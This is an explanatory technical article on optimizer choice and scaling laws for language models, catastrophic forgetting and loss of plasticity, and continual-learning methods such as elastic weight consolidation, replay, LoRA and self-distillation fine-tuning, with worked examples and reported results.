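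Volkova and colleagues got an intermediate result with batches of half a million tokens. When they replaced the token count in their law with training time on eight GPUs, Muon's data factor of 2.08 became a time factor of 1.01. Its model-size factor rose to 1.22, so Muon was still somewhat better than AdamW, but by much less than when measured in tokens. SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated set of coordinates for each matrix, had a time factor of 1.44 and a size factor of 0.92.

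AlgoPerf, a competition organized by the industry consortium MLCommons, avoids the problem by measuring how long each optimizer takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware. In 2024, a version of Shampoo won among the entries that were allowed to tune their settings, training about 28% faster than a baseline from the Adam family. Shampoo keeps running averages that describe how the gradients in a matrix's rows and columns are related. Khona and colleagues show that it reduces to Muon if these averages include only the latest gradient. The competition's tasks included translation, speech recognition and image classification but no large language models, so the 28% is evidence for this family of optimizers but not an estimate of how much they would speed up pretraining.

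### Which large models use Muon?

Liu and colleagues used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI then used a variant called MuonClip for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4, GLM 5 and Kimi K3 were also trained with Muon. According to Xin, so was Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Adoption by so many developers is good evidence that Muon is worth using at scale, since a failed run would cost them far more than a modest improvement would save. But it is little evidence of the multiplier's size, because a developer might switch for a gain of 10%, or because Muon needs only half as much memory for its running averages.

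Muon's advantage may not carry over to models already trained with AdamW. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's public model Qwen2.5-7B, Muon scored slightly lower than Adam on three benchmarks and four points lower on a fourth, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning with Muon worked best on a model also pretrained with Muon. Developers who continue to train an older model therefore have less reason to switch to Muon.

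### Has any optimizer changed the slope?

Muon's multiplier would grow with scale only if Muon had a larger exponent than AdamW. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW. Taken literally, these values mean that Muon's multiplier shrinks by about 8% with each tenfold increase in compute. But the difference is close to the rounding error, and the models covered only a sixteenfold range of compute, so it is safest to treat the exponents as equal.

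Fitting a separate curve to each optimizer is unreliable because many combinations of floor, exponent and constant fit the same points almost equally well. When Volkova and colleagues tried it, the exponent for data was 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which would mean that AdamW improves faster with more data. But the fitted floors also differed, at 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, although the floor is supposed to depend on the text and not on the optimizer. A law with shared exponents predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of the separate fits. This supports a constant multiplier, though a law with fewer adjustable numbers often predicts better even when it is too simple.

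Two 2026 papers found steeper scaling curves with better optimizers than with plain gradient descent. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* reports that the loss of a 100-million-parameter language model fell faster with more data under Muon than under gradient descent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain measured an exponent for model size of about 0.31 with a more sophisticated optimizer and 0.12 with gradient descent. At those exponents, a model trained with gradient descent would have to be larger to match one trained with the better optimizer, and the ratio of their sizes would triple each time the latter doubled. Their experiments used random-feature regression, a simplified problem in which only the last layer learns, so the effect may not carry over to large language models. Developers stopped using plain gradient descent for language models long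 ago, so neither result shows that they would get a steeper curve than they already have.

Theory also suggests that the slopes should be equal. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds that different optimizers have the same data exponent, one third, and differ only in the constant in front. The explanation is that, late in training, almost all the remaining loss comes from examples near the boundary between right and wrong answers, whichever optimizer is used. If so, improving the exponent would require changing the problem rather than the optimizer.

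Hyperball's growing advantage in longer runs is the most interesting exception. So far, the evidence covers only longer training at fixed model sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It would show a steeper curve only if the advantage also grew, or at least didn't shrink, as models got larger.

### Optimizers and algorithmic progress

Better optimizers are a small part of algorithmic progress, which includes every change in method that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a compute multiplier of 2, which halves the compute needed, equals eight months of algorithmic progress, and a multiplier of 1.1 equals about one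 month.

Most of that progress may have come from changes in slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues start from an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over the same period. When they removed individual innovations from small models and added estimates from other papers, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, at several sizes. The transformers had a better exponent, so their advantage was modest in small models but much larger in big ones. With this effect included, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. The benefit of many other innovations they tested changed little with scale.

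Small experiments can therefore badly underestimate a method that improves the exponent. Learned optimizers have shown no sign of improving it so far, since their small advantage over Muon disappears in larger models.

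## Why do networks forget old tasks and lose the ability to learn new ones?

Networks forget old tasks because training on a new task changes weights that the old ones rely on, and the new task's loss does not measure performance on the old ones. Networks that have trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. A network can have either problem without the other. A better optimizer only lowers the new task's loss faster, so it does not prevent forgetting.

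### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. The model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The model's weights start at (1, 1). Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and the model already solves it. Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 3. The model outputs 1 for this input, so its error is 2.

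If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the output minus the target, multiplied by the input. For task B this gives $(1-3)\times(1,0) = (-2, 0)$, so gradient descent raises $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The weights stop at (3, 1), which solves task B, but the model now outputs 4 on task A, an error of 2.

The model has enough capacity for both tasks, because the weights (3, −1) give 2 on task A and 3 on task B. But every pair of weights with $w_1=3$ solves task B, and gradient descent reaches (3, 1), the closest such pair to the starting point. Task B's loss does not depend on $w_2$, so training on task B leaves $w_2$ at 1.

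A network can also run out of capacity. If a third task required an output of 4 for the input (0, 1), no pair of weights would solve all three. This is less of a concern in large networks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) argues that a network with many spare weights probably has a solution to the new task close to its solution to the old one. But ordinary training does not necessarily find it, and greater size alone may not help. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which the larger models forgot more during fine-tuning.

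### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ since the end of training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ to task A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

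Each weight's importance, $F_i$, is its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, which can be estimated by averaging squared gradients. Near a minimum, $F_i$ approximates the second derivative of task A's loss, so it measures how steeply that loss would rise if weight $i$ alone moved.

The penalty has a justification in probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given both datasets satisfies

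$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the negative of task B's loss. The second contains everything that task A's data implies about the weights. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a deep network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it using a bell curve centered on the weights that solved task A. Taking the logarithm of the bell curve gives a squared penalty for moving away from those weights.

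In the two-weight model, task A's loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$. Its second derivative is 1 for either weight, so both importances are 1. With $\lambda=1$, elastic weight consolidation minimizes

$$\tfrac12(w_1-3)^2 + \tfrac12(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$$

The minimum is at (2, 1), which leaves an error of 1 on each task. Changing $\lambda$ only shifts error from one task to the other. In general, $w_1$ ends at $(3+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, and the sizes of the two errors add up to 2.

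Elastic weight consolidation can't reach (3, −1) because it treats each weight separately. Raising $w_1$ by 2 and lowering $w_2$ by 2 has no effect on task A, but the penalty counts it as two large changes. The full Fisher matrix would solve this, since it also has an entry for every pair of weights. The full penalty is $\tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$, which is zero for this move. But for a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries.

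Orthogonal gradient descent, which Hou and colleagues list among methods that modify the gradient, avoids this limitation by removing the part of each update that would change the outputs on old tasks. In the example, the output on task A depends only on $w_1+w_2$, so the weights may move only in the direction (1, −1). Moving in that direction takes them from (1, 1) to (3, −1). But the method has to store the directions it protects, and their number grows with every task.

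Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks made from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks are equally hard but need different weights. With plain gradient descent, the network began to forget the first task as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance to earlier tasks, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that the method led to much less forgetting than plain gradient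 descent but slightly impaired learning of new tasks.

In a harder test, a single agent learned ten Atari games in turn. Each game was worth up to 1 point, awarded for human-level play, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while with elastic weight consolidation the agent learned to play several games. Besides the penalty, a separate memory of recent play for each game and a few weights specific to each game also protected the agent from forgetting.

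### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into training on new ones. In the two-weight model, training on both examples together minimizes

$$\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2 + \tfrac12(w_1-3)^2$$

which is zero only at (3, −1). At (1, 1) there is no error on task A, so the first step only raises $w_1$. This creates an error on task A, and its gradient then pushes both weights down, while the gradient from task B keeps pushing $w_1$ up. As a result, $w_2$ falls until both errors are gone.

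Alternating between the tasks, training fully on each before switching, also works here, but more slowly. Training on task A again moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 0), and going back to task B moves them to (3, 0). This round reduces the error on task A from 2 to 1, and each further round halves it, so forgetting is worst when training never returns to an old task.

The main drawback of replay is that it requires keeping the old data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models* that this takes storage and raises privacy problems when the data is sensitive. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for long series of tasks because the memory needed would grow with the number of tasks.

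Mixing a small amount of old text into the new training data can be enough to prevent most forgetting in language models. Hou and colleagues describe experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, who did this while continuing to pretrain models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters, and also raised the learning rate again at the start. The models learned the new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. If the original data is unavailable, a generative model can produce substitutes. On-policy training, which uses the model's own outputs, also tends to cause less forgetting.

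### Adding separate weights

Training cannot overwrite frozen weights. In the example, a developer could freeze the weights at (1, 1) and train a separate addition of (2, 0) for task B. The model would use (1, 1) on task A and (3, 1) on task B, with no error on either.

The difficulty is deciding when to use the addition. For a new input such as (1, 0.5), the model outputs 1.5 without it and 3.5 with it, and neither task's data determines which output is right. The shared solution (3, −1) gives 2.5 without requiring that choice.

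Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to add separate weights to a language model. For a weight matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, it uses

$$W' = W + PQ$$

where $P$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, $Q$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training changes only $P$ and $Q$, which together form the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r=16$, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the nearly 17 million in $W$. One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it.

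LoRA fully protects an old ability only if the model can still run without the new adapter. Developers often merge the adapter into $W$ to avoid extra computation, and the changed weights then apply to every task. In the two-weight model, merging gives (3, 1), the same result as ordinary training. Training a single adapter on one task after another can also overwrite what it learned earlier.

Chen and colleagues note that separate modules can almost eliminate forgetting but take up more storage as tasks accumulate. The modules also weaken transfer, because learning one task has fewer ways to improve performance on another when the tasks don't share trained weights.

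### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing the network on every task after each stage of training. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. With $T$ tasks in total, the forgetting of task $j$ is the drop from its best earlier result:

$$\text{forgetting}_j = \max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}$$

Backward transfer is the average effect of later training on earlier tasks, and forward transfer is the average benefit of earlier training for tasks the network has not yet trained on:

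$$\text{backward} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big), \qquad \text{forward} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\big)$$

Here $b_j$ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task $j$. Suppose a network scores 90% on task A after learning it, but only 60% on task A after then learning task B. Forgetting is 30 points and backward transfer is −30 points. If the network scored 25% on task B before training on it, and an untrained network scores 10%, forward transfer is 15 points. Backward transfer can also be positive, when learning a new task improves performance on an old one.

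A network can become less accurate on an old task without losing the underlying knowledge. Hou and colleagues cite work on "spurious forgetting" in language models, where part of the lost accuracy could be recovered because the model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it to the old task. Freezing the model's lowest layers largely prevented this kind of forgetting.

These measures also reveal little about plasticity, because a frozen network forgets nothing even though it can't learn. To detect loss of plasticity, researchers compare how well the trained network and a freshly initialized one learn the same new task, or they repeatedly train copies of the network on a held-out task and check whether later copies learn it more slowly.

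### Loss of plasticity

The two-weight model never loses plasticity. However many tasks it has trained on, gradient descent can still bring $w_1$ to 3 as easily as it did the first time. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) showed that deep networks can lose plasticity.

In their main experiment, a network learned a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers drew the pairs at random from 1,000 ImageNet classes, which allow about half a million combinations, so later tasks were no harder than early ones. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images 250 times and was then tested on 200 others. Accuracy reached as much as 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the network did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has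 no hidden layers.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognize five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. Old images stayed in the training data, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first, the network's earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. This advantage disappeared after about 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

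Reinforcement learning can cause loss of plasticity even when the task stays the same, because the agent's training data changes as its behavior changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

In a test with permuted MNIST, larger networks lost plasticity more slowly, but even those with 10,000 units per layer showed some decline within 150 tasks. Adam, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and normalization all made the problem worse. This is a concern for language models, which usually use normalization and Adam or a similar optimizer.

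### Dormant units and continual backpropagation

Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training changes a unit's weights so that its input is negative for every example, it always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so gradient descent cannot adjust them to make the unit active again.

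Other units became near copies of each other, and the weights often grew, so each update changed them proportionally less. A new network has none of these problems because it starts with small, varied, random weights. Training gradually reduces this variety, and gradient descent does not restore it.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, restores variety by regularly resetting a few units that contribute little. For each unit, the program keeps a running average of its usefulness:

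$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or its outgoing weights are small. After each training step, the program may reset the lowest-scoring unit in a layer. It draws new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output. Because this also gives the new unit a score of zero, the program exempts it from further resets for a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000.

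Continual backpropagation rarely resets units. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, it replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. It also gave the best results on the image pairs.

Simpler methods worked well too. L2 regularization, which is similar to weight decay, kept the network learning for at least 5,000 image pairs, but in the walking task it made the weights so small that the agent could not stick to good behavior. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little random noise to every weight, maintained plasticity on the image pairs but only reduced the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 kinds of image.

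### Resets in transformers

Later work changed what to reset and when. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) resets a unit when its firing rate has effectively dropped to zero. Farias and Jozefiak report that this method performs better than competing methods and is less sensitive to hyperparameter settings.

Resetting whole units works less well in networks with layer normalization, which transformers use to keep activations at a steady scale. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) therefore resets individual weights. The method scores each weight by $|w\,g|$, where $w$ is the weight's value and $g$ is its gradient, to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. On permuted MNIST, it maintained plasticity in networks with 100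 units per layer and with ten, both with and without layer normalization.

The same researchers then trained a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, on a growing set of up to 100 classes. By the end, its accuracy was nearly 10% lower than that of one trained from scratch. Much of the gap came from layer normalization, which multiplies each activation by a learned factor, $\gamma$. This factor had shrunk drastically, which also shrank the gradients. Replacing $\gamma$ with $1+\gamma$ reduced the gap to about 4%. Resetting weights reduced it further but did not close it, while resetting units made training unstable on the last task.

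None of these experiments tested whether resets preserve old abilities, because either the old classes stayed in the training data or the researchers measured only new learning. Richard Sutton, a coauthor of both the Nature paper and the vision transformer study, has called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues write that their resets probably make forgetting worse, because a weight that is useless for the current task may be essential for an old one. They suggest also computing the scores on old examples and combining resets with replay, but did not test this.

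### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Small language models lose plasticity in very long training runs, but the effect is modest and starts later in larger models. The best evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the token tables, on eight languages in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens before the next one began, and the cycle repeated up to 48 times, for a total of about 1.9 trillion tokens. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

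At first, training on other languages usually helped with Vietnamese. The 314-million-parameter model improved on its first result by more than 1.5%, measured by its average loss while learning. Eventually every model began to get worse, the smallest two right after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The turning point roughly followed a power law:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

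$P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to deteriorate. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, learning would start to deteriorate after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. A model ten times larger can train for only about 6.7 times as long before this happens, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the problem without removing it.

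For ordinary pretraining, the delay may be long enough to avoid the problem. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts no deterioration until models reach about $10^{20}$ parameters. But developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, for example, used 15 trillion tokens, and its predicted turning point is about 10 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Its predicted turning point is about 25 trillion if we count only the 24 billion weights used per token, and about ten times that if we count all of them. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate far beyond 314 million parameters from points that fit the line imperfectly.

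The turning point is also only the start of a slow decline. The formula puts it at about 90 billion tokens for the 27-million-parameter model, but that model could still learn Vietnamese at least as well as it had after the first cycle until about 320 billion tokens.

Three of the small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of language are at most part of the cause. The researchers could not identify the mechanism. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, learning kept deteriorating after the fifth cycle without any further rise in inactive units.

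Resetting a whole language model does not seem worthwhile. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a gentler form of reinitialization, reports that fully reset models did worse in continued pretraining than models that kept their weights, even though the models that kept their weights had lost some plasticity. A language model's existing knowledge apparently helps it more than fresh weights would.

### Overtraining

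Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, they took versions of the model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on some other benchmarks. They saw no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens in a model with 7 billion parameters. Both results fit the power law from the multilingual experiments.

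However, they may not be examples of plasticity loss. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to greater sensitivity, where the same change to the weights does more damage to a model that has trained for longer. If they are right, the fine-tuned model scores lower mainly because it forgot more, and it could still be able to learn.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces this sensitivity to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. Gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta$ becomes unstable where the loss curves more steeply than about $2/\eta$, so the weights can settle in these sharp regions only once the rate falls. Fine-tuning from a sharp region changes the model's internal features more. In SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped when the pretraining learning rate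 began to fall. By this account, overtraining makes models more plastic and less stable.

The timing suggests a causal link, but Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved one. Falling learning rates are probably not the whole explanation. In experiments with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

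Whatever the cause, changes to pretraining can make models easier to fine-tune. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up. Their models had a higher pretraining loss than models trained with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 points higher on average than the best alternative at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion.

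Stronger weight decay has a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that the usual setting of 0.1 was too low for the best results after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss of the values tested, but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model.

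A model that learned after release would need to stay plastic through hundreds or thousands of updates, but these studies fine-tuned each model only once. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite one study that trained language models with more than a billion parameters on eight successive tasks, which may be too few for loss of plasticity to appear.

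## Can a language model gain new skills without losing old ones?

Language models with 4 to 7 billion parameters have learned three or four new skills in a row and kept their earlier abilities. In each case, the model trained mostly on text it had written itself. In one experiment, however, this approach left a model able to solve almost nothing.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy training, which means that the model learns from someone else's text, such as answers by human experts or a stronger model. Its loss is

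$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the training data, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, so the model writes the answers:

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

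The advantage $A$ is positive for answers that score better than the model's usual attempts and negative for worse ones. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each prompt several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

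In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two kinds of training make a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions or tool use (choosing a software function and filling in its inputs), and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. They used GRPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

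The language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed when it learned the new task with GRPO, but fell substantially when it learned with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in math, where even a small gain on the new task from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this result by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

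$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows as $P$ assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, where A and B are both correct. If every demonstration gives B, supervised fine-tuning moves all the probability to B. The new model's divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally. In the ideal case, it removes C and keeps A and B in their original proportions, at 75% and 25%. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, which is the minimum for a model that is always correct.

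Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to this closest solution when rewards are either 0 or 1 and the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape. Real networks may not meet the second condition.

They tested the explanation on a small network that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The divergence on digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. A single curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the overall size of the weight changes explained only 34%. Weighting each change by its importance to the old task, much as elastic weight consolidation does, raised this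 to 58%.

In another test, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between gaining new skills and keeping old ones. Off-policy training can therefore preserve old abilities if its targets are close enough to what the model would already do. On-policy training is a practical way to get such targets.

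Learning from wrong answers does not seem to be why GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On the chemistry questions, reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An off-policy method that also trained on wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

The explanation is still incomplete. The proof concerns the new model's divergence from the original, but the best predictor was the original's divergence from the new model. The divergence used in the proof explained 93% of the variation in the small network. Nobody has shown how a shift in outputs on one task damages unrelated abilities.

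### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but for many skills a developer has only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which turns demonstrations into on-policy training. The same model serves as student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the demonstration.

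For each prompt, the student first writes an answer. The program then shows the teacher the prompt and a demonstration, and computes which tokens the teacher would consider likely at each position of the student's answer. Finally, the optimizer moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

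where $c$ is the demonstration and $\bar\theta$ is the teacher's weights. In practice, the opposite direction of the divergence, computed token by token, worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta+\alpha\,\theta$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. A teacher with fixed weights could not benefit from the student's progress and gave worse results. Using the student's current weights made training unstable.

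SDFT works only if the model performs better after seeing a demonstration. On a tool-use benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the tasks on its own and 100% when given a demonstration for each task. The demonstrations contained the right answers, so copying could explain this score, but Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 responses from the teacher, which is the model when given a demonstration, and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was also fairly close to the original model, with a divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The 0.68 nats is the divergence of the teacher, which the student learns to match, not of the trained student.

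They then trained separate copies of the model on three skills. The "older abilities" columns below give the average score on six general benchmarks, where the original model scored 65.5.

| New skill | Original model, new skill | Supervised fine-tuning, new skill | Supervised fine-tuning, older abilities | SDFT, new skill | SDFT, older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
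| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Instruction following declined most. After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3 to 35.3, but with SDFT it fell only to 66.8.

A single model also learned all three skills one after another. With SDFT, it maintained its performance on each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next one.

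Both the teacher and the on-policy training contributed to the results on tool use. A student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance did better than one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than one trained with SDFT.

SDFT depends on in-context learning, so it works better in larger models. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion parameters, but was 4 points ahead with 7 billion and 7 points ahead with 14 billion. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer at every step. It also had trouble with bigger changes of behavior, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it did not already do so.

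### A related method that forgot more

Self-distillation gives feedback on every token, while GRPO gives one score per answer. More detailed feedback can speed up learning, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that it can also cause more forgetting. They tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method by Hübotter and colleagues that is related to SDFT, but not SDFT itself. In SDPO, the teacher receives feedback or a correct solution, and in these experiments it received a solution that had already proved correct.

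Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on math, science, tool use and coding, in that order. The table gives its accuracy in percent before training and after all four stages. The frozen teacher had fixed weights, and the moving teacher was a running average with $\alpha=0.05$.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
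| Competition math | 32.7 | 57.3 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| Science questions | 50.5 | 61.9 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 57.7 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 0.0 |
| Logic puzzles (no training) | 81.6 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 0.0 |

SDPO with a frozen teacher learned math faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% after the math stage compared with GRPO's 44.7%. By the end, it had lost almost all of its gain in math, but its science score had improved and stayed high.

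Forgetting explains only part of the decline. Accuracy on tool use fell from 48.5% to 37.4% while the model was training on it. But when SDPO trained the original model on tool use alone, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.5%. The earlier stages apparently made SDPO less effective at training the new skill.

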